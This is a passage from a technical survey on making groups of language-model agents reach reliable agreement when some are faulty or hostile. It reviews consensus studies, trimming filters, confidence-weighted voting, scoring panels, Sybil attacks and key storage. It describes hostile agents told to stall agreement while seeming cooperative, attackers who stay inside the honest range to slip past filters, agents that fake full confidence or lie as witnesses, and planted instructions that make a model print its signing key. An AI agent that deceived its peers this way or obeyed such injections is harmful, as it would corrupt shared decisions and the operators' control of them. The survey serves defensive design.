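*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes the simplest of these experiments. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents have to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer one result over another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid agreement only if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

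The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a faulty agent ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as the group grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

A fixed rule solves this version in one round. Every agent sends its number to the others and adopts the smallest number in the group. The models had no such rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing, but at the start almost every agent proposes a different number, so there is no majority to follow. If two agents each switch to the other's number, they still disagree.

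With the larger model, adding a warning to the instructions that hostile agents might be present lowered the share of successful runs from 75.4% to 59.1% and about doubled the number of rounds the agents needed. No hostile agent was present in either case, so the warning itself caused the difference. This is a problem for a group of agents that is supposed to watch for hijacked members.

### Adding hostile agents

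Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running on the larger model. The hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Most of the failed runs reached the 50-round limit and very few ended with a wrong number, so the failures were mostly of liveness rather than safety.

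Two details of the game probably made these timeouts more likely. The two-thirds threshold counts all agents, including hostile ones that never vote to stop. With three or four hostile agents, stopping requires eight votes, so all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents' instructions also said that to win, all agents must propose the same number. An agent that takes this literally will keep going as long as even one hostile agent disagrees.

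In another respect the game was easier than a real attack, because the hostile agents could not send different messages to different agents, block other agents' messages or impersonate anyone. All honest agents therefore saw the same proposals, and the rule of adopting the smallest number would still have produced agreement in one round.

That number might have come from a hostile agent, though, and Berdoz and colleagues would then count the run as invalid. No rule can always avoid this. If nine agents send nine different numbers and one agent is hostile but otherwise behaves normally, the hostile agent could have sent whichever number the rule selects. The usual validity condition is weaker, but the strict definition does not explain the experiment's low success rates, because wrong numbers were rare.

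### Removing the highest and lowest values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. They added a filter, written in ordinary code, that sorts the other agents' proposals and removes the f lowest and the f highest before a model receives them. Such filters are called mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) filters and date back to 1980s work on approximate agreement. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) credits a 2013 paper by LeBlanc and others with the weighted form, which also works in networks where some agents don't receive messages from all the others.

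Suppose the seven agents have to agree on how many minutes to wait before they all halt. Agents 1 to 5 are honest and propose 20, 22, 25, 27 and 30. Agents 6 and 7 are hostile, and both propose 1. The average of all seven numbers is 18, which is lower than any honest agent wanted. With f = 2, the filter works on the sorted list

1, 1, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30

and removes 1, 1, 27 and 30. The remaining numbers are 20, 22 and 25, with an average of about 22.3.

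The result always lies between the lowest and highest honest proposals. If a hostile agent's number remains after filtering, the filter has removed two numbers above it and two below it. Only one other agent is hostile, so at least one of the removed numbers on each side came from an honest agent.

The filter also limits equivocation. Suppose Agents 6 and 7 send 1 to Agents 1 and 2, but 49 to Agents 3, 4 and 5. Agents 1 and 2 again get 22.3. The other three are left with 25, 27 and 30, and get 27.3. The honest agents were up to 10 minutes apart and are now at most 5 apart. If the hostile agents keep doing this, the gap falls to 3.3 minutes in the next round and continues to shrink.

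Each model in the experiment saw the filtered list and proposed its own number, which did not have to be an average of the list. The next table gives the share of runs, out of ten per entry, in which all 15 honest agents ended with the same number. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | Hostile agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
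| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

With no hostile agents and no filter, the groups agreed in 70% to 90% of runs. In theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven hostile ones, so the unfiltered groups sometimes failed at a task well within that limit.

The filter clearly helped, but ten runs are too few to measure precisely by how much. At temperature 0.5 with two hostile agents, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 2% to 40% without the filter and 72% to 100% with it. When Anand and Pappas varied the number of rounds, the unfiltered success rate with two hostile agents was 40% after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30. With six or nine hostile agents, it never exceeded 10%, regardless of the number of rounds.

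Designers rarely know the true number of hostile agents, so Anand and Pappas also set f to 6 when there were actually none, two or four. The filtered groups agreed in every run. Even with no hostile agents, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. With no attacks to block, it probably helped by removing 12 numbers from the list, which left the models very little to disagree about.

The hostile agents were also easy to filter out because they were told to push the group toward very high or very low numbers and weren't told about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. Suppose three honest agents have settled on 24 and two on 26. If the hostile agents propose 1 and 49, the filter leaves 24, 24 and 26, and the models will probably move to 24. If both propose 26 instead, it leaves 24, 26 and 26. Once some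 honest agents have moved to 26, the hostile agents can switch to 24. They may be able to keep the group divided without ever proposing a number outside the honest agents' range.

This works only because the models can respond differently to the same list. If code made every agent adopt the middle number, all agents with the same list would agree immediately.

The success rates in the two studies are not comparable because the studies define valid agreement differently. If eight honest agents all end with 25 but none of them started with it, Anand and Pappas count this as a success, while Berdoz and colleagues count it as invalid. Anand and Pappas also stop each run after a fixed number of rounds, so their agents never have to decide whether they have finished.

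The filter needs values that can be sorted, so it doesn't carry over directly to written answers, which require other methods.

### Do larger models do better?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated either game with frontier models, the most capable ones available. Related experiments suggest that larger models would do better, but don't show that they would be reliable.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested a yes-or-no version without faulty agents. Each agent could talk only to its neighbours in a network of 4, 8 or 16, and a run succeeded only if all agents gave the same final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67% of runs. Choosing between two answers is much easier than choosing among 51 numbers. Some models also struggled to elect a single leader, which many consensus protocols require,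 and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in only 19% of these runs.

Grötschla and colleagues tested networks of 100 agents only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and success fell to nearly zero. Some decline is inevitable when one agent's mistake makes the whole run a failure. If each agent independently gives the right answer 99% of the time, all the agents are right in 85% of runs with 16 agents, but in only 37% of runs with 100. Transcripts of the smaller networks showed that runs also failed because agents often settled on a common strategy too late, or followed their own without telling their neighbours.

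More recent models can reach agreement, but slowly. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), groups running on GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 9, 11 and 14 rounds, respectively. Every round includes at least one model call, so the long delays calculated in the previous section apply too. Conflicting goals make agreement much rarer. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents running on open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games. Groups that had not agreed by round 30 tended not to agree later.

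*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested several 2025 models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic coordination problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can get a second one and they deadlock. When acting simultaneously and without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%.

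For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed only the procedure. One round of messages before each action hardly helped, and 87% of runs still deadlocked. No runs deadlocked with three rounds, or when the instructions told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. They tested each of these two changes in only 20 runs, so the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. Still, the results suggest that models do far better when they have a procedure to follow than when they must invent one.

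### Passing messages on

Most of the broadcast protocols rely on agents to forward what they receive. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests forwarding on its own. Each of 25 agents holds an encrypted message and a key to some other agent's message. It must get its own message to the agent with the right key, usually through several intermediaries, and then receive the decrypted text back. Every agent knows the complete network and which agent holds the key to its message, so the task requires no guessing. No agent is hostile, and the network loses no messages.

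In a chain of agents using a fixed message format, GLM-5.2 completed 91% of the exchanges, Gemma4-31B completed 85%, and Qwen3.5-4B completed 3%. GLM-5.2 was the largest of the eleven open models, with 753 billion parameters. The better models completed every exchange when all traffic went through one central agent, so the difficulty grew with the number of intermediaries.

The errors resemble the faults in the theory. When agents running gpt-oss-120b received several requests at once, they handled one and discarded the rest, which is an omission fault. In the chain, GLM-5.2 sent twice as many messages as necessary, and 45% of them were duplicates. A fixed message format did not reliably prevent errors, since seven of the eleven models did better on average when they could write freely. Kostromin and colleagues did not test proprietary models, but users of any model could instead use an ordinary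 routing program, which would solve the task without errors.

Even a message that arrives intact can be misunderstood. In a test from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and had to look up one entry. It answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had eight times as much room to reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the meaning of messages in ordinary language can also drift over several rounds, even if no single step contains an obvious error. Such drift is a problem for a protocol that compares votes for "stop", because the word must mean exactly the same thing to every agent.

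### Agreement and accuracy

A group can also agree on a wrong answer, or disagree even though its combined answer is right. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) measured accuracy and agreement separately in 1,872 runs with GPT-5.6 and Claude models, none of them hostile. In the harder of two staffing tasks, six agents each had different facts about how many workers a company needed. Two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another was that a previously added contract had been cancelled. Code took the median of the agents' final estimates as the group's decision.

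When the agents explained their estimates to each other, this median was accurate in 68% of runs, but the agents agreed with each other in only 42%. A group can therefore produce a good decision without persuading every member, provided that code combines the answers. The agents hadn't been told to agree, so the 42% doesn't mean they couldn't. Further discussion didn't always help. Of the 193 groups that reached an accurate answer at some point, 37 later lost it at least once.

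Explanations still helped in the easier task, where four agents only had to combine their facts. Gao found that groups were both accurate and in agreement in 220 of 240 runs with explanations, compared with 8 of 240 when they exchanged only numbers.

The same openness to explanations lets a liar mislead the group. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of a story in which people move an object around, and asked where it ended up. Together, the agents had enough information to answer. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. When all five agents were honest, a majority of the four whose answers counted found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When the fifth agent, which had seen the final move, lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, a majority agreed on the false location, and the rest ended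 without a clear answer.

One liar among five is within the limit of every protocol in the earlier sections, but these protocols don't prevent false testimony.

Removing a lying agent before the discussion didn't stop its lie from misleading the others. In a test with GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues had the key witness testify and then leave before the discussion. The remaining agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when the witness had said nothing useful. Their success rate was 47 percentage points lower when it had lied, because honest agents kept repeating its claim.

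The models did not necessarily reason badly. Besides the liar, only one agent had seen the final move, so the others had to weigh one account against the other. In some stories the liar invented an additional move that the others may have been unable to disprove. "Unknown" could then have been the most reasonable answer. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion, false majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that even without a liar, groups running on some small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, confidently agreed on false claims.

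### What to leave to the model

These results are another reason, besides cost and delay, to put the protocol in ordinary code and use the model only for judgement. They don't prove that models can't run a protocol, because neither Berdoz and colleagues nor Anand and Pappas gave their models one to follow. Both studies tested whether small models could find a way to agree by themselves. A frontier model with the rules of PBFT in its instructions might follow them quite well, as the rule about forks suggests.

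Following the protocol quite well is not enough, because the proofs count any agent that breaks a rule as faulty. A model that forgets it has already sent an ECHO for "stop" and sends another for "continue" has equivocated, even if it meant no harm. In the fork experiment with three rounds of messages, agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. If two of the seven agents have been hijacked, a mistake by any of the other five puts the number of faulty agents above the limit of two. If each of those five has a 5% chance of making a mistake in a decision, this happens in about 23% of decisions.

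Code can follow the rules exactly, but it can't judge whether Agent 3's report of deletions is plausible. The program could therefore pass the report to the model and accept only "confirm", "reject" or "unsure" as an answer. The program then signs the answer, sends it once and counts the votes. If the model replies that it would like to wait for Agent 5's opinion, the program asks again, and records "unsure" if it still has no valid answer when time runs out.

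*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a programming language for coordinating language models. In one example, two models independently judge whether a patient has a certain disease, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. The workflow fixes which messages each model sends and receives, so the two can't wait for each other forever. It can't guarantee that a model ever finishes its answer, so a time limit is still necessary.

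Designers also have to decide what the models see before they vote. When the evidence is spread across agents, voting in complete isolation would be useless. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown" before the agents heard from each other. But shortening the discussion would not have helped much against the liar, because about 85% of the final gap in correct majorities was already present once the agents had read the testimonies.

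Sharing the underlying records seems more promising than sharing opinions about them. In another test by Chu and Shen, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. When they shared only their estimates of the probability that the two matched, the combined prediction was right in 44 of 60 cases. When code forwarded the specifications to a model, the model was right in all 60. Similarly, Agent 2 may know which backups were due for deletion while Agent 3 knows which have disappeared. Neither agent alone can tell whether anything is wrong, so the program should attach both lists to the report before it requests votes.

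## Filtering and weighting the answers of language models

PBFT can compare two votes for "stop" character by character, but this doesn't work for incident reports, because agents may describe the same event in different words. If nine files are missing, Agent 2 may write that nine backups have disappeared and Agent 5 that every copy since Monday is gone. Written answers also vary in quality, and one agent that has worked through the evidence can be right when six others have guessed. Several research groups have therefore proposed methods that give some answers more weight than others or discard the worst ones. The methods differ mainly in who judges an answer: the agent that wrote it, a separate panel, or every agent that receives it.

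### Weighting answers by the writer's confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, let each agent's confidence decide how much its answer counts. Their method, CP-WBFT, takes an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 from every agent. It obtains the confidence with one of two probes:

- The prompt-level probe asks the model to state its confidence next to its answer.
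- The hidden-level probe estimates it from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while it writes. A small classifier, trained on earlier right and wrong answers, turns them into a confidence. On test questions it told right answers from wrong ones about 85% of the time in mathematics, and 93% to 95% of the time in safety assessment.

Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group's result is then the answer r with the highest average confidence,

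(1/|A_r|) · Σ C_i, summed over all agents i in A_r,

where A_r is the set of agents that now support r, and C_i is the confidence of agent i. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two agents answer "1" with confidence 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers "2" with confidence 0.80. CP-WBFT averages the confidences for each answer, which gives 0.50 for "1" and 0.80 for "2", so the group settles on "2". An ordinary weighted vote would add up the confidences and choose "1", by 1.00 to 0.80. Averaging therefore lets one confident agent overrule any number of less confident ones.

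#### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works when six of seven agents, or 85.7%, are faulty, and contrast this with the classical limit of one third. But the "faulty" agents in their experiments are copies of a weaker model that follow the same instructions as the stronger one and report their answers and confidence honestly. By the first section's definition, all seven agents are therefore correct, even when their answers are wrong. The prompt-level tests put one GPT-4o-mini agent among six GPT-3.5-Turbo agents, and the hidden-level tests put one Llama 3.1 agent among six Llama 3 agents. For each task, Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions that the stronger model tends to get right and the weaker one wrong.

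The table shows the share of agents with the right answer before and after the exchange, and how often the group's result was right. In the star network, all messages pass through one central agent, which is a weak one here.

| Probe and network | Maths: agents right | Maths: group right | Safety: agents right | Safety: group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, fully connected | 70% → 90% | 90% | 26% → 30% | 30% |
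| Prompt-level, star | 67% → 69% | 90% | 17% → 4% | 20% |
| Hidden-level, fully connected | 14% → 100% | 100% | 14% → 100% | 100% |
| Hidden-level, star | 14% → 29% | 100% | 14% → 29% | 100% |

The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. With the prompt-level probe, the group got at least nine of the ten questions right in every network tested. But between 59% and 70% of the agents had the right answer before they exchanged anything, so on average more than half of the six weak agents were already right. The hidden-level test was harder because only one agent in seven started with the right answer, but the group still got every question right.

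The safety questions came from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. The prompt-level probe was tested on ten harmless questions, so the right response was always to answer. The group was right on only two to four of them, and in three of the seven networks fewer agents were right after the exchange than before. This may be partly because the instructions asked the model how strongly it felt that it should answer, rather than how sure it was of being right. With the hidden-level probe, the group again reached the right result every time, on a different set of ten questions, half of them harmless. These tests did not measure whether agents can judge a report about another agent.

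#### Why the one-third limit still holds

The one-third limit applies when agents can't check what others tell them. In the first section's example with a coordinator and two agents, B cannot deduce what the coordinator told C. But an agent can solve a mathematics problem alone. If every correct agent could do so reliably, each could ignore the others, and a group of seven would withstand six hostile members without exchanging messages. Agreement among the correct agents is trivial in that case, though, because there is only one.

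The experiments therefore measure how well a strong model's answer spreads among weaker ones, and it doesn't always spread far. In the star network with the hidden-level probe, only two of the seven agents held the right answer at the end, although the group's result counted as right on all ten questions. Someone has to collect all the answers and confidences to compute that result, and the group has to trust the collector.

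A hostile agent can also claim to be certain. If five correct agents report with confidence 0.9 that the backups are intact, and Agent 6 reports with confidence 1.0 that they are gone, Agent 6's answer wins. The hidden-level probe doesn't prevent this if Agent 6 runs on a machine that an attacker controls, because the attacker can send any number.

### Voting on a leader's answer

Agents other than the author can judge an answer. BlockAgents, a 2024 system, divides the agents into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which assess them. The evaluators record the results on a blockchain, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The first evaluator to produce a valid block of records becomes the leader, and the others debate its proposal. If a majority does not accept it within a fixed number of rounds, a new leader takes over.

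Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, propose a similar system called Trusted MultiLLMN. Every model answers the user's question, and a leader puts its answer to a vote much like HotStuff's. The other models vote for it only if they rate it above their own. Votes are weighted by the quality of a model's answers and how trustworthy it has been, and the leader needs about two thirds of the weight. To save time, only a core group votes and passes the result on to the rest. Luo and colleagues report that in simulations their protocol was faster and more secure than several others and produced better answers than a single model. They list the blockchain's overhead and delays between the models as drawbacks.

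With weighted votes, the hostile agents' share of the weight matters rather than their number. Weighting helps against agents that are always unreliable, but an attacker can behave well for months to gain weight and then use it for one important lie. The quorum argument from the first section holds for weighted votes only if all agents use the same weights. Luo and colleagues define the weights separately for each pair of agents, so Agent 2 may trust Agent 6 more than Agent 7 does. Unless the group first agrees on the weights, two agents could each count two thirds of the weight for different answers.

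### Letting a panel score all the answers

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, criticise both systems for depending on a leader. If several faulty leaders follow one another, the group repeats the slow model calls for each. A mediocre answer can also win, because if the leader's answer is the fourth best among seven agents, the leader and the three agents with worse answers are enough for a majority.

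Jo and Park's own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. Workers answer the question independently and send their answers to the evaluators by reliable broadcast.
2. Each evaluator's model gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for instance for logical consistency and for not contradicting known facts.
3. The evaluators broadcast their scores to each other. Code then combines all the scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

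The combination uses the geometric median. If evaluator k gives an answer the list of scores A_k, the geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

z = argmin Σ ‖z − A_k‖, summed over all evaluators k.

For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. When each answer has several scores, the lists of scores are like points in space that all pull z toward themselves with the same force, regardless of distance.

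Suppose five evaluators score an answer on two criteria. The four honest ones give (14, 17), (15, 15), (16, 16) and (17, 14), and a hostile one gives (0, 0). The average is (12.4, 12.4), which is below every honest score on both criteria. The geometric median is (15, 15). Its distances to the five points add up to about 27, compared with about 36 for the average. If the scale allowed the hostile evaluator to give (−100, −100), the average would fall to (−7.6, −7.6), but the geometric median would stay at (15, 15).

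#### Accuracy

Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice problems. The workers were small open models, and the evaluators were larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The system chose the right answer for 71 questions, compared with 64 for a vote that requires a two-thirds majority and 50 for a simple majority vote.

The comparison is less favourable to DecentLLMs than it looks, because Jo and Park did not hold real votes but assumed that the leader's answer was always the worst one that could still win. With nine workers, this is the fourth-best answer for the two-thirds vote and the fifth-best for the majority vote, so the leader never has the best answer. They also don't report how well one of the stronger evaluator models does when asked directly, which would show how much the workers contribute.

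The scores for one question show how much the result depends on the evaluators. The winning answer was right and had a combined score of 88.2 out of 100. But a wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than two of the five right answers, and two honest evaluators gave it full marks. The one hostile evaluator made little difference. It gave 100 to a hostile worker's answer and 0 to all the others, but that answer still finished last with 28.5.

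Jo and Park then kept the eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones. An honest worker's answer won with up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, the hostile worker's answer won, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered the hostile ones eight to seven. An honest majority limits how far hostile evaluators can move the geometric median, but the limit becomes loose when the two sides are almost equal in number and the honest scores are scattered. The ordinary median of the total scores, a simpler rule, might have done better here. If the honest evaluators gave the same scores as in the detailed example, it would have put the best answer ahead of the hostile one, by 66 to 39.

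#### Delay

DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds, however many agents were hostile. For the leader-based designs, the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents. Jo and Park simulated the message patterns of these designs and assumed the worst case, in which every hostile agent leads before an honest one does. If the first leader is honest, the added delay doesn't occur.

Having no leader therefore helps most when slow models must judge each leader's proposal afresh. In PBFT, where code counts the votes, replacing a silent leader can take a couple of seconds. A wait of 221 seconds is far too long to interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

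DecentLLMs also relies on a known limit on message delay. The evaluators have to wait for the slowest permitted worker, so Jo and Park recommend a generous timeout. In return, the system can provide strict agreement, because the correct evaluators all compute the same result if they have all received the same lists of scores by the deadline. The broadcast secures this agreement whatever formula the evaluators use afterwards, so it must finish on time even when the sender is faulty, which Dolev–Strong guarantees but Bracha's protocol doesn't.

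### Letting each receiver judge

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* objects that CP-WBFT lets hostile agents set their own weight. It also criticises DecentLLMs for needing a link between every worker and every evaluator, and for being fragile when scores vary widely. Its alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores what senders claim about their answers. Each agent writes an answer and scores it from 0 to 1 with its own model. Then it repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

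1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Its model solves the problem independently, compares the result with each neighbour's answer and scores that answer.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the lowest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it expects to have.
4. Its model reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

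Let s_ij be agent i's score for agent j's answer, and s_ii its score for its own. If L_i is the set of neighbours with s_ij < s_ii, agent i keeps all its neighbours except the F lowest-scoring members of L_i. Suppose F = 3 and Agent 2 scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the answers that scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. SAC discards only low-scoring answers, unlike the trimming filter in the previous section.

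Agents that discard messages might cut themselves off from the rest, so SAC also sets a condition for the network. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. A fully connected network of seven agents satisfies this for F = 3, since the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each linked to at least four agents outside it. Some networks with fewer links also satisfy it, and use fewer tokens because each agent reads fewer answers. Under this condition, every agent still has at least one neighbour's answer after filtering, and information from at least one agent can reach all the others.

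#### Results against a hostile agent that claims certainty

The tests compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents over six rounds. Most groups had four agents running a strong model, two running a weak one and one hostile agent. The HMMT test had four strong agents and three hostile ones. The hostile agents sent a weak model's stored answer to a different question and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the results for fully connected networks. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students.

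| Test and strong model | Strong agents right, CP-WBFT | Strong agents right, SAC | Majority right, CP-WBFT | Majority right, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 43% | 80% |
| 30 everyday reasoning questions, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 10% | 93% |

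CP-WBFT fails once a single agent lies about its confidence. Using a better model doesn't help, because the rule makes even GPT-5.6 Sol agents replace right answers with a wrong one reported with higher confidence.

SAC mostly preserves the strong agents' initial accuracy, though it fell slightly in these four tests. In the HMMT test, all four strong agents had every problem right before the discussion. They were a majority of the seven agents, so an ordinary vote on the first answers would have been right every time, compared with 93% after six rounds of SAC. Discussion was more useful for small open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

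The attack was also easy to detect by reading the answers, because they belonged to other questions. A hostile agent that writes a plausible solution with one hidden error would be much harder to filter out, and the paper lists its use of a single attack as a limitation. SAC can also fail without an attack, because an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own wrong answer.

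An agent can judge an answer only if it knows enough to check it. If only Agent 3 saw Agent 6 delete a file, Agent 2's model has nothing to compare the report with, so its score reflects how convincing the report sounds. The lying witness in the experiment by Yan and colleagues exploited this.

SAC needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds. Thirteen of these calls must run one after another, which takes more than two minutes at ten seconds per call.

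### Asking the same question many times

Randomised smoothing is meant to make each agent's own judgement more stable. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), each agent queries its model repeatedly, adding a little random noise to the input each time. The agent discards the most extreme outputs and averages the rest. It also questions its neighbours several times in this way. If the first few outputs vary a lot, it takes more samples.

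The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Divide the possible outputs into ranges, and suppose the most likely range has a probability of at least p_A and any other at most p_B. If the noise has standard deviation σ and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the most likely range stays the same as long as the false part of the input is smaller than

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

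With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is about 0.13. Hu and colleagues tested ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents in a ring, which had to agree on a number between 0 and 1 while some of them sent false values. The honest agents' average deviation from an attack-free run was 0.125 without smoothing and 0.013 with it.

The guarantee covers only small falsehoods. A hostile agent that reports 0.9 instead of 0.3 exceeds the limit in this example, and it can repeat the same lie however often its neighbours ask. The method also needs numerical answers, because there is no obvious way to add a small, measurable amount of noise to a written report. It seems better suited to a model that gives erratic answers than to one that lies.

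### When a better answer is enough

CP-WBFT and SAC improve the average answer under some conditions, but they don't guarantee that all correct agents end with the same answer. After six rounds of SAC on the 100 MATH problems, the majority answer was right on 80%, while the strong agents were right 78% of the time and the weak agents 34%. If the agents had been deciding whether to stop, some would have stopped and the rest would have continued.

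For some decisions this doesn't matter. If Agent 2 believes the report about Agent 6, it can make an extra copy of the backups or alert a person, which does little harm if the report is false and is useful even if Agent 5 disagrees and does nothing. The methods are also more reliable when the program attaches the underlying records to the report, as suggested in the previous section, so that every agent can check the claim.

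Revoking Agent 6's credentials is different because it disables an agent, and the others need to know whether it has happened. The group can still use SAC first to help each model choose "confirm", "reject" or "unsure". Ordinary code then runs PBFT on these votes. Filtering makes the votes more likely to be right, and PBFT ensures that all correct agents act on the same result.

A stop order needs no filtering at all, because code can check the operator's signature.

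## How many faults to plan for: identities, copies and shared mistakes

A protocol with n = 7 and f = 2 works only if the group has seven separate members and no more than two of them are faulty at once. The proofs assume both numbers, but neither is easy to establish with AI agents. Starting another agent takes almost no money or effort, many agents run on the same model, and agents that follow every rule can still make the same mistake.

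### One party behind many agents

Suppose the company lets any program on its network join the group. An attacker who has hijacked Agent 6 can then start more agents on the same machine, each with its own name and key. With six correct agents and m hostile ones, the one-third limit requires m < (6 + m)/3, so m must be below 3. Agent 6 and two newcomers are enough to violate this limit. Even if the group raises its quorum as it grows, 13 hostile agents out of 19 can produce valid certificates without any correct agent.

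John Douceur described this as the Sybil attack in 2002. He considered networks without a central authority, where members can only test each other, for instance by setting puzzles that keep a whole computer busy. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. The members must also set all the puzzles at the same time, or one computer can solve them one after another under different names. References from existing members don't help much, since false identities can vouch for each other. Douceur concluded that under realistic conditions only a central authority can prevent the attack.

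A company already has such an authority. The operator can keep a list of members with one public key for each, and the agents can ignore everyone else. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a list like this in SQA, a system in which AI agents vote on proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. The program that carries out the changes checks every vote against the listed keys and ignores any key that arrives with the votes. New members must also prove that they hold the private key matching their public key. SQA merges many signatures into one, and without this proof an attacker could construct a public key that lets it forge a merged signature in everyone's name.

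Current communication standards for agents don't provide a membership list. In Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), every agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how to log in. The 2025 versions let the publisher sign this card, and callers identify themselves with ordinary web methods such as access tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses access tokens for connections over the web, and its 2025 versions make authorization optional. These methods can establish whether a caller may use a service, but not how many members a group has or whether two of them belong to the same party.

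*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard with public registries for the identity and reputation of agents. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were in final form. A public registry also doesn't stop anyone from registering a hundred agents. According to the paper, setting up one common type of programmable account costs about 18 times as much as a simple payment, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

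Even a strict membership list limits only the number of identities. If a single cloud account holds all seven members' private keys, whoever takes over that account controls the whole group.

### Keeping the keys away from the model

The ordinary program that handles an agent's messages should store the private key, and the language model should never have access to it. If Agent 6's model could read the key, an attacker might get the model to print it by planting an instruction. The attacker could then sign messages as Agent 6 from anywhere, even after someone has shut Agent 6 down.

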